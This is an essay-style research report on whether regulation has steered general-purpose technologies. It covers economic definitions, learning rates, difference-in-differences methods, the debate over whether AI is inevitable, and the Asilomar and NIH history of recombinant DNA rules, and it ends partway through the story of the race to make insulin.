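# Has regulation changed the path of general-purpose technologies? The historical evidence and what it implies for advanced AI

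## What it means for a rule to change a technology's path

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, and a growing number of economists put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. Governments have many levers, or ways to alter a technology's trajectory (the path it takes), such as bans, licenses, conditions on research money, export restrictions and subsidies. How well these levers work is disputed. The inevitability claim holds that societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, and that a rule can at most delay them for a while. History offers evidence on this, but it needs careful interpretation because a technology can change course for many reasons besides the rule, and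 few past technologies closely resemble AI.

### Which technologies count as general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out the concept of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They gave such a technology three traits. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. It has room to improve, so over the decades it does its basic job better and more cheaply. It also has what they called innovational complementarities, meaning that advances in the technology make research in the industries that use it more productive, and inventions in those industries make improving the technology more profitable.

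Electric power shows all three. At the start of the twentieth century, electric motors supplied under 5% of the horsepower installed in American factories; by 1930 they supplied over 80%. Meanwhile, the price of power fell steadily and the motors improved. The complementarity was between electric motors and a new factory layout. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so managers had to group them near the engine according to how much power they drew. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could put it wherever the work required. Lower power bills were a small part of the gain. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey trace Ford's assembly line to this new layout and better machine tools.

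An ordinary invention stops raising productivity once everyone has it. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general-purpose technology has a longer-lasting effect because each improvement sets off another round of inventions elsewhere. A rule on such a technology therefore also affects products in other industries that nobody has thought of yet, which makes its costs and benefits hard to foresee. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that without any rule, the technology's maker and its users both invest less than would be best for everyone, because neither can collect all the gains that their work brings to the other. They summed up the market result as "too little, too late". On this account, the unregulated path depends on how a few industries happen to organise themselves, and there is no special reason to treat it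 as the natural one.

The line between general-purpose technologies and others is blurry. Bekar and colleagues use six characteristics, of which the most useful addition is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitute, meaning that no other technology does much the same job at a similar cost. This answers the economic historian Alexander Field's complaint that a felt-tip pen also has many purposes, because a pencil is a close substitute for the pen. Other tests are less reliable. In 2004, Moser and Nicholas counted how widely later patents cited electrical ones and concluded that electricity was no more general than chemicals. Bekar and colleagues reply, convincingly, that inventors of washing machines and computers seldom cite electricity in their patents, although their products would be useless without it.

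Among the technologies most relevant to a comparison with AI, electricity, semiconductors (the transistor and the chips that grew out of it) and the internet are plainly general-purpose technologies. Cars qualify under the definition used by Bekar and colleagues, which includes a technology with a single broad use if most of the economy relies on it. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining pieces of DNA from different sources, is arguable. In *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, Feldman and Yoon (2012) compared the technique's founding patents with a control group of similar origin and called it a "credible GPT candidate". Bekar and colleagues would instead classify modern biotechnology as a whole as the general-purpose technology, with recombinant DNA as one part. Genetically modified crops are an application of the technique, encryption is a component of computing, and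 solar power is one of several ways to make electricity. Nuclear power, human cloning and nuclear weapons do not qualify.

Not everyone would accept that last sentence. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies, next to computers and the internet. He was interested in radical technical changes that grew out of military research, and nuclear power was certainly one. But his own history weakens the case for calling it general-purpose. He wrote that the electric utilities that bought reactors thought of them as one more way to boil water, which coal and gas also do.

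The cases that fail the test are worth studying because economists label technologies general-purpose only after they have succeeded. Bekar and colleagues note that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. If a rule had stunted some technology early on, that technology would now be classed as narrow, and a historian who looked only at the successes would miss it and find that rules never stop general-purpose technologies. Nuclear power may be a technology that rules stunted in this way.

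The narrower technologies also show how a given policy tool works, including whether it reaches the people building the technology, whether firms or laboratories abroad continue anyway, and whether buyers have alternatives. They are a poor guide to how a rule fares when much of the economy already depends on what it restricts. A ban on human cloning, for example, meets little commercial resistance. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because governments badly wanted them, so any restraint there (a decision not to develop or use a technology that looked feasible and valuable) is evidence about rivalry between states.

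AI fits the three traits well. Baily and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 half of American workers had used AI at work. Surveys of firms put use anywhere from about 17%, in a Census Bureau sample made up mostly of small firms, to 88%, in a McKinsey sample heavy with large corporations. Baily and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and they list many follow-on inventions, from coding assistants to robot control. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the similar phrase "general-purpose AI" for models that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas calling AI a general-purpose technology is a claim about the economy around it.

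### Five things a rule can change

People who argue about whether regulation "works" on technology often have different results in mind. A rule can change:

- Whether anyone builds the technology. Laws against human reproductive cloning aim at this.
- When it arrives. Ruttan judged that the American aircraft, computer, semiconductor and internet industries would all have come substantially later without military money.
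- How much of it people build. In the late 1970s American utilities stopped ordering new reactors, though they went on to finish many that were already under construction. Ruttan put the halt down to safety, health and environmental concerns.
- What form it takes. In countries without patent laws, nineteenth-century inventors concentrated on fields such as food processing and scientific instruments, where they could protect an idea by keeping it secret, as Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, found.
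- Where it happens, or who does it. After the United States limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, the recovery in American output came from elite universities and from scientists with foreign partners, according to Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*.

Under the inevitability claim, rules may affect a technology's timing but make no lasting difference to the other four outcomes, or at least to whether the technology appears at all. Moser's study shows why counting inventions is too crude a test of this claim. She found no evidence that patent laws raised the number of innovations, but the laws did change what people invented.

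One of these outcomes can also lead to another. A delay can shift an industry to another country, and a limit on how much people build can determine whether the technology survives, because the price of many technologies depends on how many units manufacturers have already made.

### Learning rates

Economists measure that dependence with the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The usual model makes cost proportional to a power of cumulative production:

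C ∝ x^(−b)

Here C is the cost of one unit, x is the total number of units (or the total capacity) produced to date, and b is a constant that the researcher estimates from data. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, as a percentage, is

LR = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

If a technology has a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output cuts its unit cost by 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. A unit that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51.20 after three, by which point cumulative output is eight times its starting level.

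Early doublings come quickly, since going from 1,000 units to 2,000 is far easier than going from a million to two million. A subsidy that pays for the first few thousand units can therefore lower the cost a lot, and a rule that stops construction at that stage can keep the cost from falling further.

When costs rise with experience, b and the learning rate are both negative. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115% for American nuclear plants, which means that construction costs rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of capacity. After three doublings, a plant would cost nearly ten times as much.

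The formula describes a pattern but does not explain it. Costs may fall because workers gain practice, because materials get cheaper, or because research continues elsewhere in the meantime. Similarly, a negative rate does not prove that regulation drove costs up.

### Telling a rule's effect from other causes

The claim that a rule changed a technology's path implies that the technology would have developed differently without the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it by comparison, in three main ways.

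Researchers can compare countries that had the rule with countries that did not. Moser did this with the catalogues of two world fairs, London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, which listed both patented and unpatented inventions from countries with and without patent laws. Such comparisons can mislead because countries differ in many other ways, and may have adopted or rejected a law because of the industries they already had.

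Researchers can compare the same place before and after a rule. The productivity of American nuclear construction workers dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant led regulators to demand more documentation and inspection. But construction productivity was falling across the country anyway, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate a rule's effect from other changes happening at the same time.

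The remedy is to compare an affected group with an unaffected one over the same period. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the pace at which workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites than in construction generally, so the national slump accounts for only a small part of the nuclear decline. Economists call the formal version difference-in-differences. One takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the control group:

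effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a field of research goes from 100 papers a year to 130 after a government restricts it, while a similar, unrestricted field goes from 100 to 200. The comparison suggests that the restricted field would have reached 200 without the rule, so it is 70 papers, or 35%, short even though its output grew.

Furman and colleagues used this method on the 2001 stem cell policy. They traced the later papers that cited core stem cell papers published before the policy. As a control, they used papers on RNA interference, a biology breakthrough from about the same time, which the policy did not affect. American stem cell research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered.

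They set three conditions for a control group: the rule must not affect it, it must have resembled the affected group beforehand, and the two groups would probably have followed the same course afterwards without the rule. Data can't settle the last condition, so they recommend asking scientists in both fields whether the match makes sense. It also helps if the rule came as a surprise, because people who see a rule coming change their behaviour in advance.

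When no single place is a suitable control, researchers can combine several. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California, which in 2004 committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, with a synthetic state, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble it. California published about 20% more stem cell papers than the synthetic state.

Even a good comparison doesn't show which of several combined causes was responsible. Eash-Gates and colleagues instead broke the rising cost of the reactor's containment building into changes in thicknesses, wages, prices and rates of work, then assigned each change to a cause. Direct interference from safety requirements accounted for about a third of the increase between 1976 and 2017. They acknowledge that safety rules may also have contributed to redesigns and falling morale on site, so the full share could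 be larger.

Researchers can compare people a rule binds with people it leaves alone, but this works less well when activity can move. If American scientists respond to a funding limit by working in laboratories abroad, American output falls and foreign output rises, so the gap between them counts each relocated paper twice. The comparison shows that work has moved, but it exaggerates the loss to science as a whole. A rule on a general-purpose technology may leave hardly any industry untouched, and a treaty that nearly every state has joined leaves few outsiders to compare. In such cases historians have to rely on what governments and firms were planning, what they were able to build, and what they gave up. That evidence can make a counterfactual plausible but cannot quantify it.

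## The argument that technology cannot be steered

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of an AI company, make an unusually blunt version of the claim that technology cannot be steered in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the water by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the stream eventually reaches the bottom because physical limits and economic incentives have already settled its route. They conclude that machines able to do entire jobs will displace tools that only help workers, and that people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for somebody else to do it.

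The founders' company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a recruitment pitch to software engineers. An engineer who believes full automation will come anyway has less reason to turn down a job there. The founders therefore benefit if readers accept the argument, which is a reason to check it closely but does not make it wrong.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention, arguing that if inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, no single inventor matters much. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice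 of a nearly identical design. They see the same pattern in AI. Based on Nvidia's chip revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on street grids, used the concept of zero, traded with currency and kept standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that any society facing the problem will find it.

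They accept that governments have held some technologies back. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job at a similar cost. They regard nuclear weapons as the fair test because no conventional weapon is a close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

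Proponents of this argument cite the Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, which licensed and censored printing, and count this as a failure because Protestantism grew anyway. But those rulers wanted to control what printers published, not to do without the press, so their failure is poor evidence about whether rules can restrain a technology.

### Where the argument comes from

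The argument is about a century old. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, and concluded that an invention will come once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, recalls Merton's remark that scholars had themselves repeatedly discovered this pattern since the early nineteenth century. Merton went further than his predecessors by treating multiple discovery as the normal case and discoveries made by only one person as the ones that need a special explanation. Lemley brought the idea into patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, pointing out that Thomas Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that Sawyer and Man had already developed.

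The economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* extended the argument from single inventions to whole societies. He argued that technology advances through a fixed sequence of stages, and that the stage a society has reached shapes how it organises work. But he limited the claim to the age of capitalism, when people had unleashed technical change and had barely begun to build institutions to guide it. In a later essay, which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas quotes in *No True Scotland*, Heilbroner wrote of an "economic force field" that makes technical change easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Under capitalism, the pursuit of profit pushes firms in the same direction. Heilbroner's claim is narrower than the one Barnett and colleagues make about civilisation in general, and it allows for institutions that counter that pressure.

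The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more abstract version, the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture includes no dates, so it is consistent with a delay of several centuries.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in more detail than any of these writers what compels a society to adopt a technology it would rather avoid. He calls his theory military–economic adaptationism. Scholars who opposed determinism liked to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", a point he repeated in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his theory, a society may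 ignore a new technology for as long as its rivals do. Once one group adopts it and gains an advantage, that group takes markets, resources or territory from the others until they adopt it too or lose their position. This can happen without frequent wars, because leaders who expect the pressure act on it in advance.

His main case is Japan. He says the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill died out. This lasted roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

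The political scientists Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders fear attack or coercion, and that leaders respond with policies that speed up the adoption of new technology. This supports Dafoe, but it fits badly with the idea that policy is powerless, since competition affects adoption through policy. It also implies that the pressure to adopt a given technology should weaken if rivalry between states weakens or if rivals can bind one another by agreement.

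### What the claim predicts

As a statement about the whole of civilisation, the inevitability claim is too loose to test. The explanations that Barnett and colleagues give for particular cases are more definite, and three predictions follow from them:

- Rules hold only where a good substitute exists, as with nuclear power.
- Rules fail where a technology gives those who adopt it a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, as with nuclear weapons.
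- Rules can delay a technology but never prevent it.

Human cloning fits the prediction about substitutes poorly, because nothing else produces a genetic copy of a person, unless ordinary reproduction counts as a substitute. Barnett and colleagues explain the absence of cloning by how slowly its benefits arrive. In practice, then, they allow that a rule can hold if a technology has a good substitute or is slow to benefit its users, and they expect it to fail only when neither is true. Their argument therefore covers far fewer technologies than the image of the stream suggests.

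### How often inventors converge

Lists like Merton's show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because nobody compiled the matching list of inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that start from a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at some point in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of losing any one project to a competitor was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database before they publish, which makes overlapping work visible, and independent teams overlapped on 2.9% of proteins. Among some 6.3 million American patents, about 0.02% led to a formal ruling on which of two parties had invented first.

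Clancy then asked what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If someone else has a probability p of publishing the idea in any year, the chance that nobody has published it after n years is

(1 − p)^n

If p, the yearly chance that someone else finds a lost idea, is 2 to 3%, the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. The idea in a typical paper, once lost, would therefore probably stay lost for two decades. More people work on important ideas. In the biology data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If this extra attention raises p to 10%, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%.

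Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically significant and searched for rival efforts. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a plausible version or tried to build one. For 72, or 38%, more than one person had succeeded or come close. The count of 105 is generous, since it includes a 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. The count of 72 may be too low, because people usually stop working on an invention when they hear that somebody else has made it.

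Wars have provided something closer to an experiment. The First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in the Central Powers. After 1914, the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. The work of American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. A Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years learned in 1990 that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such questions. Clancy takes this to mean that the main lines of knowledge would develop much the same way under different circumstances, but the details would not. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* he argues that governments can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, though the major paradigms will tend to appear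 eventually.

Even if simultaneous invention were more common, that would not settle whether rules can steer technology. It would mean that stopping one inventor does not stop an invention. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same customers, so a law that changed those conditions would have affected both of them. Moser's nineteenth-century inventors responded to such shared conditions. Where there was no patent protection, they moved together towards fields in which they could keep secrets. Simultaneous invention also concerns only the first working version, while most regulation is aimed at how many copies people then build, in what form and in which country.

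### The wheel and the missing exceptions

The fullest reply to Mechanize came from Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users and so gives him a commercial interest in opposing Mechanize. His *Technocalvinism* names the doctrine after John Calvin's teaching that God has already decided who will be saved, and attacks the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that separate civilisations developed for themselves. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya laid paved roads, one of them over 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago objects that porters could have used barrows and handcarts, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded the animals' backs instead of using carts.

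The wheel is good evidence against a fixed order of invention, but weaker evidence that governments can steer technology, because no ruler forbade carts. Wheeled transport also eventually reached Mexico. Drago counts its arrival as diffusion rather than invention, which is reasonable in an argument about what societies discover by themselves. But the distinction is little help to a government that wants to keep a technology out, since what a rival invents will reach it too, as Dafoe argues.

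Defenders of inevitability sometimes dismiss such cases by saying that premodern societies were not properly technological. Maas calls this the "no true Scotland" argument. He examined five ways of deciding which civilisations count, including monumental building, military resilience and contribution to the industrial revolution, and found that none draws a defensible line. For example, if roads, stone buildings and armies define a civilisation, then civilisations converge on them by definition. Barnett and colleagues cannot make this argument anyway, because the Aztecs are their own best example. Someone who follows Heilbroner and restricts the claim to market economies can dismiss the wheel as a counterexample, but must then also give up the street grids and standing armies as evidence.

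### Can any case count against the claim?

Drago's most serious objection is that the claim is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when conditions allow, but later limit this to technologies with a decisive advantage. If that advantage is judged by whether people built the technology, any technology that was never built can be dismissed as lacking it, so no example could disprove the claim.

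The charge is partly fair, but the predictions can be repaired. A historian can judge whether nuclear power had good substitutes from the prices of coal and gas, without knowing what happened to reactors. A historian can also judge whether a technology promised a quick advantage from what generals, ministers and company directors expected when they made their decisions. The prediction that rules delay technologies but never prevent them is harder to repair, because without a deadline any missing technology can be described as late. Barnett and colleagues say that cloning might take centuries to pay off, so by their reasoning its absence in 2200 would not count against the prediction.

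Whether Japan's restrictions on guns under the Tokugawa count as steering technology depends on the time span considered. Dafoe uses the policy to show that competition eventually takes away a society's choice, while Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists it as a case of successful restraint that lasted 250 years. They agree on the main facts but differ on whether two centuries is a long time. It is long enough for most purposes of government. Japan was also protected by the sea, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out, and a state on the Asian steppe could hardly have sustained the same policy.

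Delaying a technology can matter even if its arrival is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a writer who describes himself as more of a technological determinist than most people, answers Mechanize with the example of the British Empire. It argues that the empire was too expensive to last, so its parts were bound to become independent. But Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a slower arrival gives a society more time to prepare for a dangerous technology. Delay also means more deaths if the technology would have saved lives, as he expects of self-driving cars. These considerations don't settle how fast to go, but they show that "we may as well hurry" does not follow from "it will come anyway". And if a technology gets cheaper as more of it is produced, as the learning rate describes,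 an early delay can leave it permanently behind its competitors.

Other critics object that a single decision can change history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, the following decades might have gone very differently. But the example only partly addresses whether technology can be steered, because the missiles existed whatever Petrov did. The objection is stronger for projects that depend on a few officials, such as OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network that a committee cancelled. A determinist can still answer that Russians eventually got the internet. Dafoe observes that scholars who study events closely tend to find choices, while those who study long periods tend to find trends, and he thinks both may be right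 at their own scale. His own career fits this view. After studying long-run trends as an academic, he became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and then left to advise DeepMind's leaders from inside the company, partly because he believes that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on who takes part in the decisions.

Drago's stronger objection is that governments can create substitutes, whose supply Barnett and colleagues treat as a given. Public money supported renewable energy for years while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and it is now competitive. If rules hold where substitutes exist, a government that wants to restrict a dangerous technology can fund an alternative first. This is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.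 Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts that it is easy, because someone has to identify two workable paths, find that the market is not already pursuing the better one, and foresee where each would lead. As a modest example of what one might hope for, he suggests that engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car.

### Technologies that nobody built

Any judgement about whether rules have prevented a technology depends on how historians count technologies that were never built. Maas's *Paths Untaken* lists several dozen candidates. Some are long delays, such as the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733 after about five thousand years of weaving. Others are projects that states dropped. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological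 weapons, or "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most ended without a bomb.

Maas argues that any list of technologies that states chose not to build is too short. Weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, while projects that officials quietly shelved get little attention, and their records may not survive. Historians also tend to misread the shelved projects they do find. They assume that the technology would not have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Both problems hide restraint and make technology look more inevitable than it was.

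It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a failed technology for one that was deliberately given up. A government that cancels an unworkable weapon may say it did so on principle. Maas concedes that in some of his cases officials thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous. The American military put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did that job better. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. This was hardly restraint, and researchers elsewhere returned to the goal when better chips made it realistic.

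Since the two errors pull in opposite directions and nobody knows the size of either, a count of cases cannot show how common restraint is. Maas's catalogue shows that restraint happens, as Merton's list shows that multiple discovery happens, but neither includes the total number of cases needed to work out how often. Individual cases can still be informative if the people who made the decision thought that the technology would work, thought it worth having, and gave it up for some reason other than cost or performance. Letters, budgets and minutes from the time are better evidence of this than later explanations. It also helps to know whether anyone else with similar knowledge went ahead. England's sawmills come close to meeting these conditions. Dutch mills were already sawing timber by wind power, so there was little doubt that the machinery worked. According to Maas, English investors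 and inventors still avoided it for a very long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

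## Safety conditions on research: recombinant DNA

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA) with an enzyme, splices in DNA from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign DNA every time it divides, and if it can read a gene in that DNA, it also makes the protein the gene encodes. Biologists first reported the technique in 1972. Two years later, the leading researchers in the field asked their colleagues to stop some of the work, although they knew the technique worked and badly wanted the results. The US government then replaced the pause with safety conditions on research grants.

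### From one experiment to a pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that an escaped strain could spread a cancer gene among people and urged Berg to stop. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. Mertz had doubts of her own, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). She had come from MIT, where biologists were already arguing about who would control genetic engineering.

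Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made the technique much easier in 1973. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy formed a committee led by Berg. By October, Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students had used bacteria to copy frog DNA.

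Berg's committee published its letter in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria a drug resistance their species did not already have, or that would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids. It also advised them to think hard before splicing any animal DNA into a plasmid, because the DNA might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and it called for an international meeting.

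Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. But *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study of the episode's possible lessons for preparing for AI risks, found that everyone observed it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. Berg later wrote that industrial laboratories observed it too.

About 150 scientists from 15 countries attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers expected no consensus and planned to issue the report as their own statement. On the last evening a law professor frightened many of the participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. The next day the participants insisted on a vote and backed the report by a large majority. Cohen voted against it, as did James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed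 the 1974 letter and then changed his mind.

Asilomar ended the pause for most experiments, provided that scientists designed containment into them and, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, matched it to the estimated risk. A few experiments still had to wait.

### How the guidelines worked

An NIH advisory committee met the day after Asilomar closed and spent more than a year turning the conference's report into rules. In *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the government's official journal, NIH acknowledged that the rules were stricter than the Asilomar scientists had recommended.

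The guidelines banned some experiments and gave each of the others two containment ratings. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by the NIH official Talbot, describes both scales. The first, which ran from P1 to P4, set requirements for the laboratory. P1 meant a laboratory like those where hospitals grow bacteria from their patients. P2 added safety cabinets for certain steps, and P3 added an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports on airtight cabinets, with further barriers around the cabinets.

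The second scale covered the organism. EK1 was K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, carrying a plasmid or virus from a specified list. For EK2 and EK3, biologists disabled the strain further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce outside a laboratory, or sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to send data on how well it survived to NIH before anyone could use it. Work on riskier genes required a higher combination of the two scales. Work on the rat insulin gene required controlled airflow, a change of clothes and monitored waste. Work on natural human DNA required P4, and hardly any laboratories qualified except military ones built for germ warfare.

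NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. It released them on 23 June 1976 and applied them at once to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The other main federal funders soon adopted them, so nearly every academic biologist in the country had to comply. Companies spending their own money were exempt, because the original version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

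Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 to close this gap, but they disagreed on many of the provisions and no bill reached the floor of either house. Some towns and states made the guidelines compulsory for everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months.

Firms mostly complied with the NIH rules, although they had no legal duty to. NIH began a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees. Several asked permission to grow recombinant bacteria in batches of more than ten litres. Grace attributes this to social pressure, and adds that companies had more money to spend on safety than universities did. The rules were already much lighter by 1980, which weakens this as evidence that firms will follow strict safety rules voluntarily.

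Evidence about the bacteria led NIH to start loosening its rules. At a workshop in June 1977, specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the K-12 strain of E. coli into a cause of disease. After two rounds of public comment, NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted those NIH considered least hazardous, and put more non-scientists on the committees. It also set up a procedure for anyone to propose changes, and NIH then amended the rules about every three months. By 2015 the rules placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

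### The race to make insulin

Insulin shows how the rules affected a particular product. In the 1970s people with diabetes injected insulin from cattle and pigs. Three American teams set out to make bacteria produce human insulin. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) covers each team's work.

Two teams wanted to copy the natural gene by collecting the RNA that a pancreas cell uses to make insulin, converting it back into DNA and splicing that into a plasmid. Howard Goodman and William Rutter's group at UCSF got the rat gene into bacteria in early 1977, but it broke the guidelines by using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved and had not yet certified. Stern writes that Rutter halted the work when he learned of the breach, whereas Yi writes that the scientists kept analysing the bacteria after they knew. The group eventually destroyed the bacteria,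 repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published that result. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Copying the human gene required P4, so both groups went abroad. The drug company Eli Lilly sent Axel Ullrich, the UCSF group's main cloner, to one of its sites in France, where the containment rules were slightly laxer. Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard, with money from the new firm Biogen, spent a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Both trips failed, partly or wholly because the scientists' material became contaminated around the time they travelled. Gilbert's team discovered the contamination only after a good deal of work, when it was too late to start again.

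The third team belonged to Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Boyer had seen rule breaches derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. He hired two chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the gene from off-the-shelf chemicals. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. They were strict about human and animal DNA for fear that a fragment taken from a cell might include an unknown virus, whereas chemists who assemble a gene piece by piece know what is in it.

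The first artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years to make, but Itakura cut the time to weeks. In 1977 the team made somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin. It then turned to insulin, with Genentech's cloners working in a rented warehouse. The team produced insulin's two chains in separate bacteria and joined them afterwards, succeeding on 24 August 1978, while Ullrich and Gilbert were still struggling with the natural gene.

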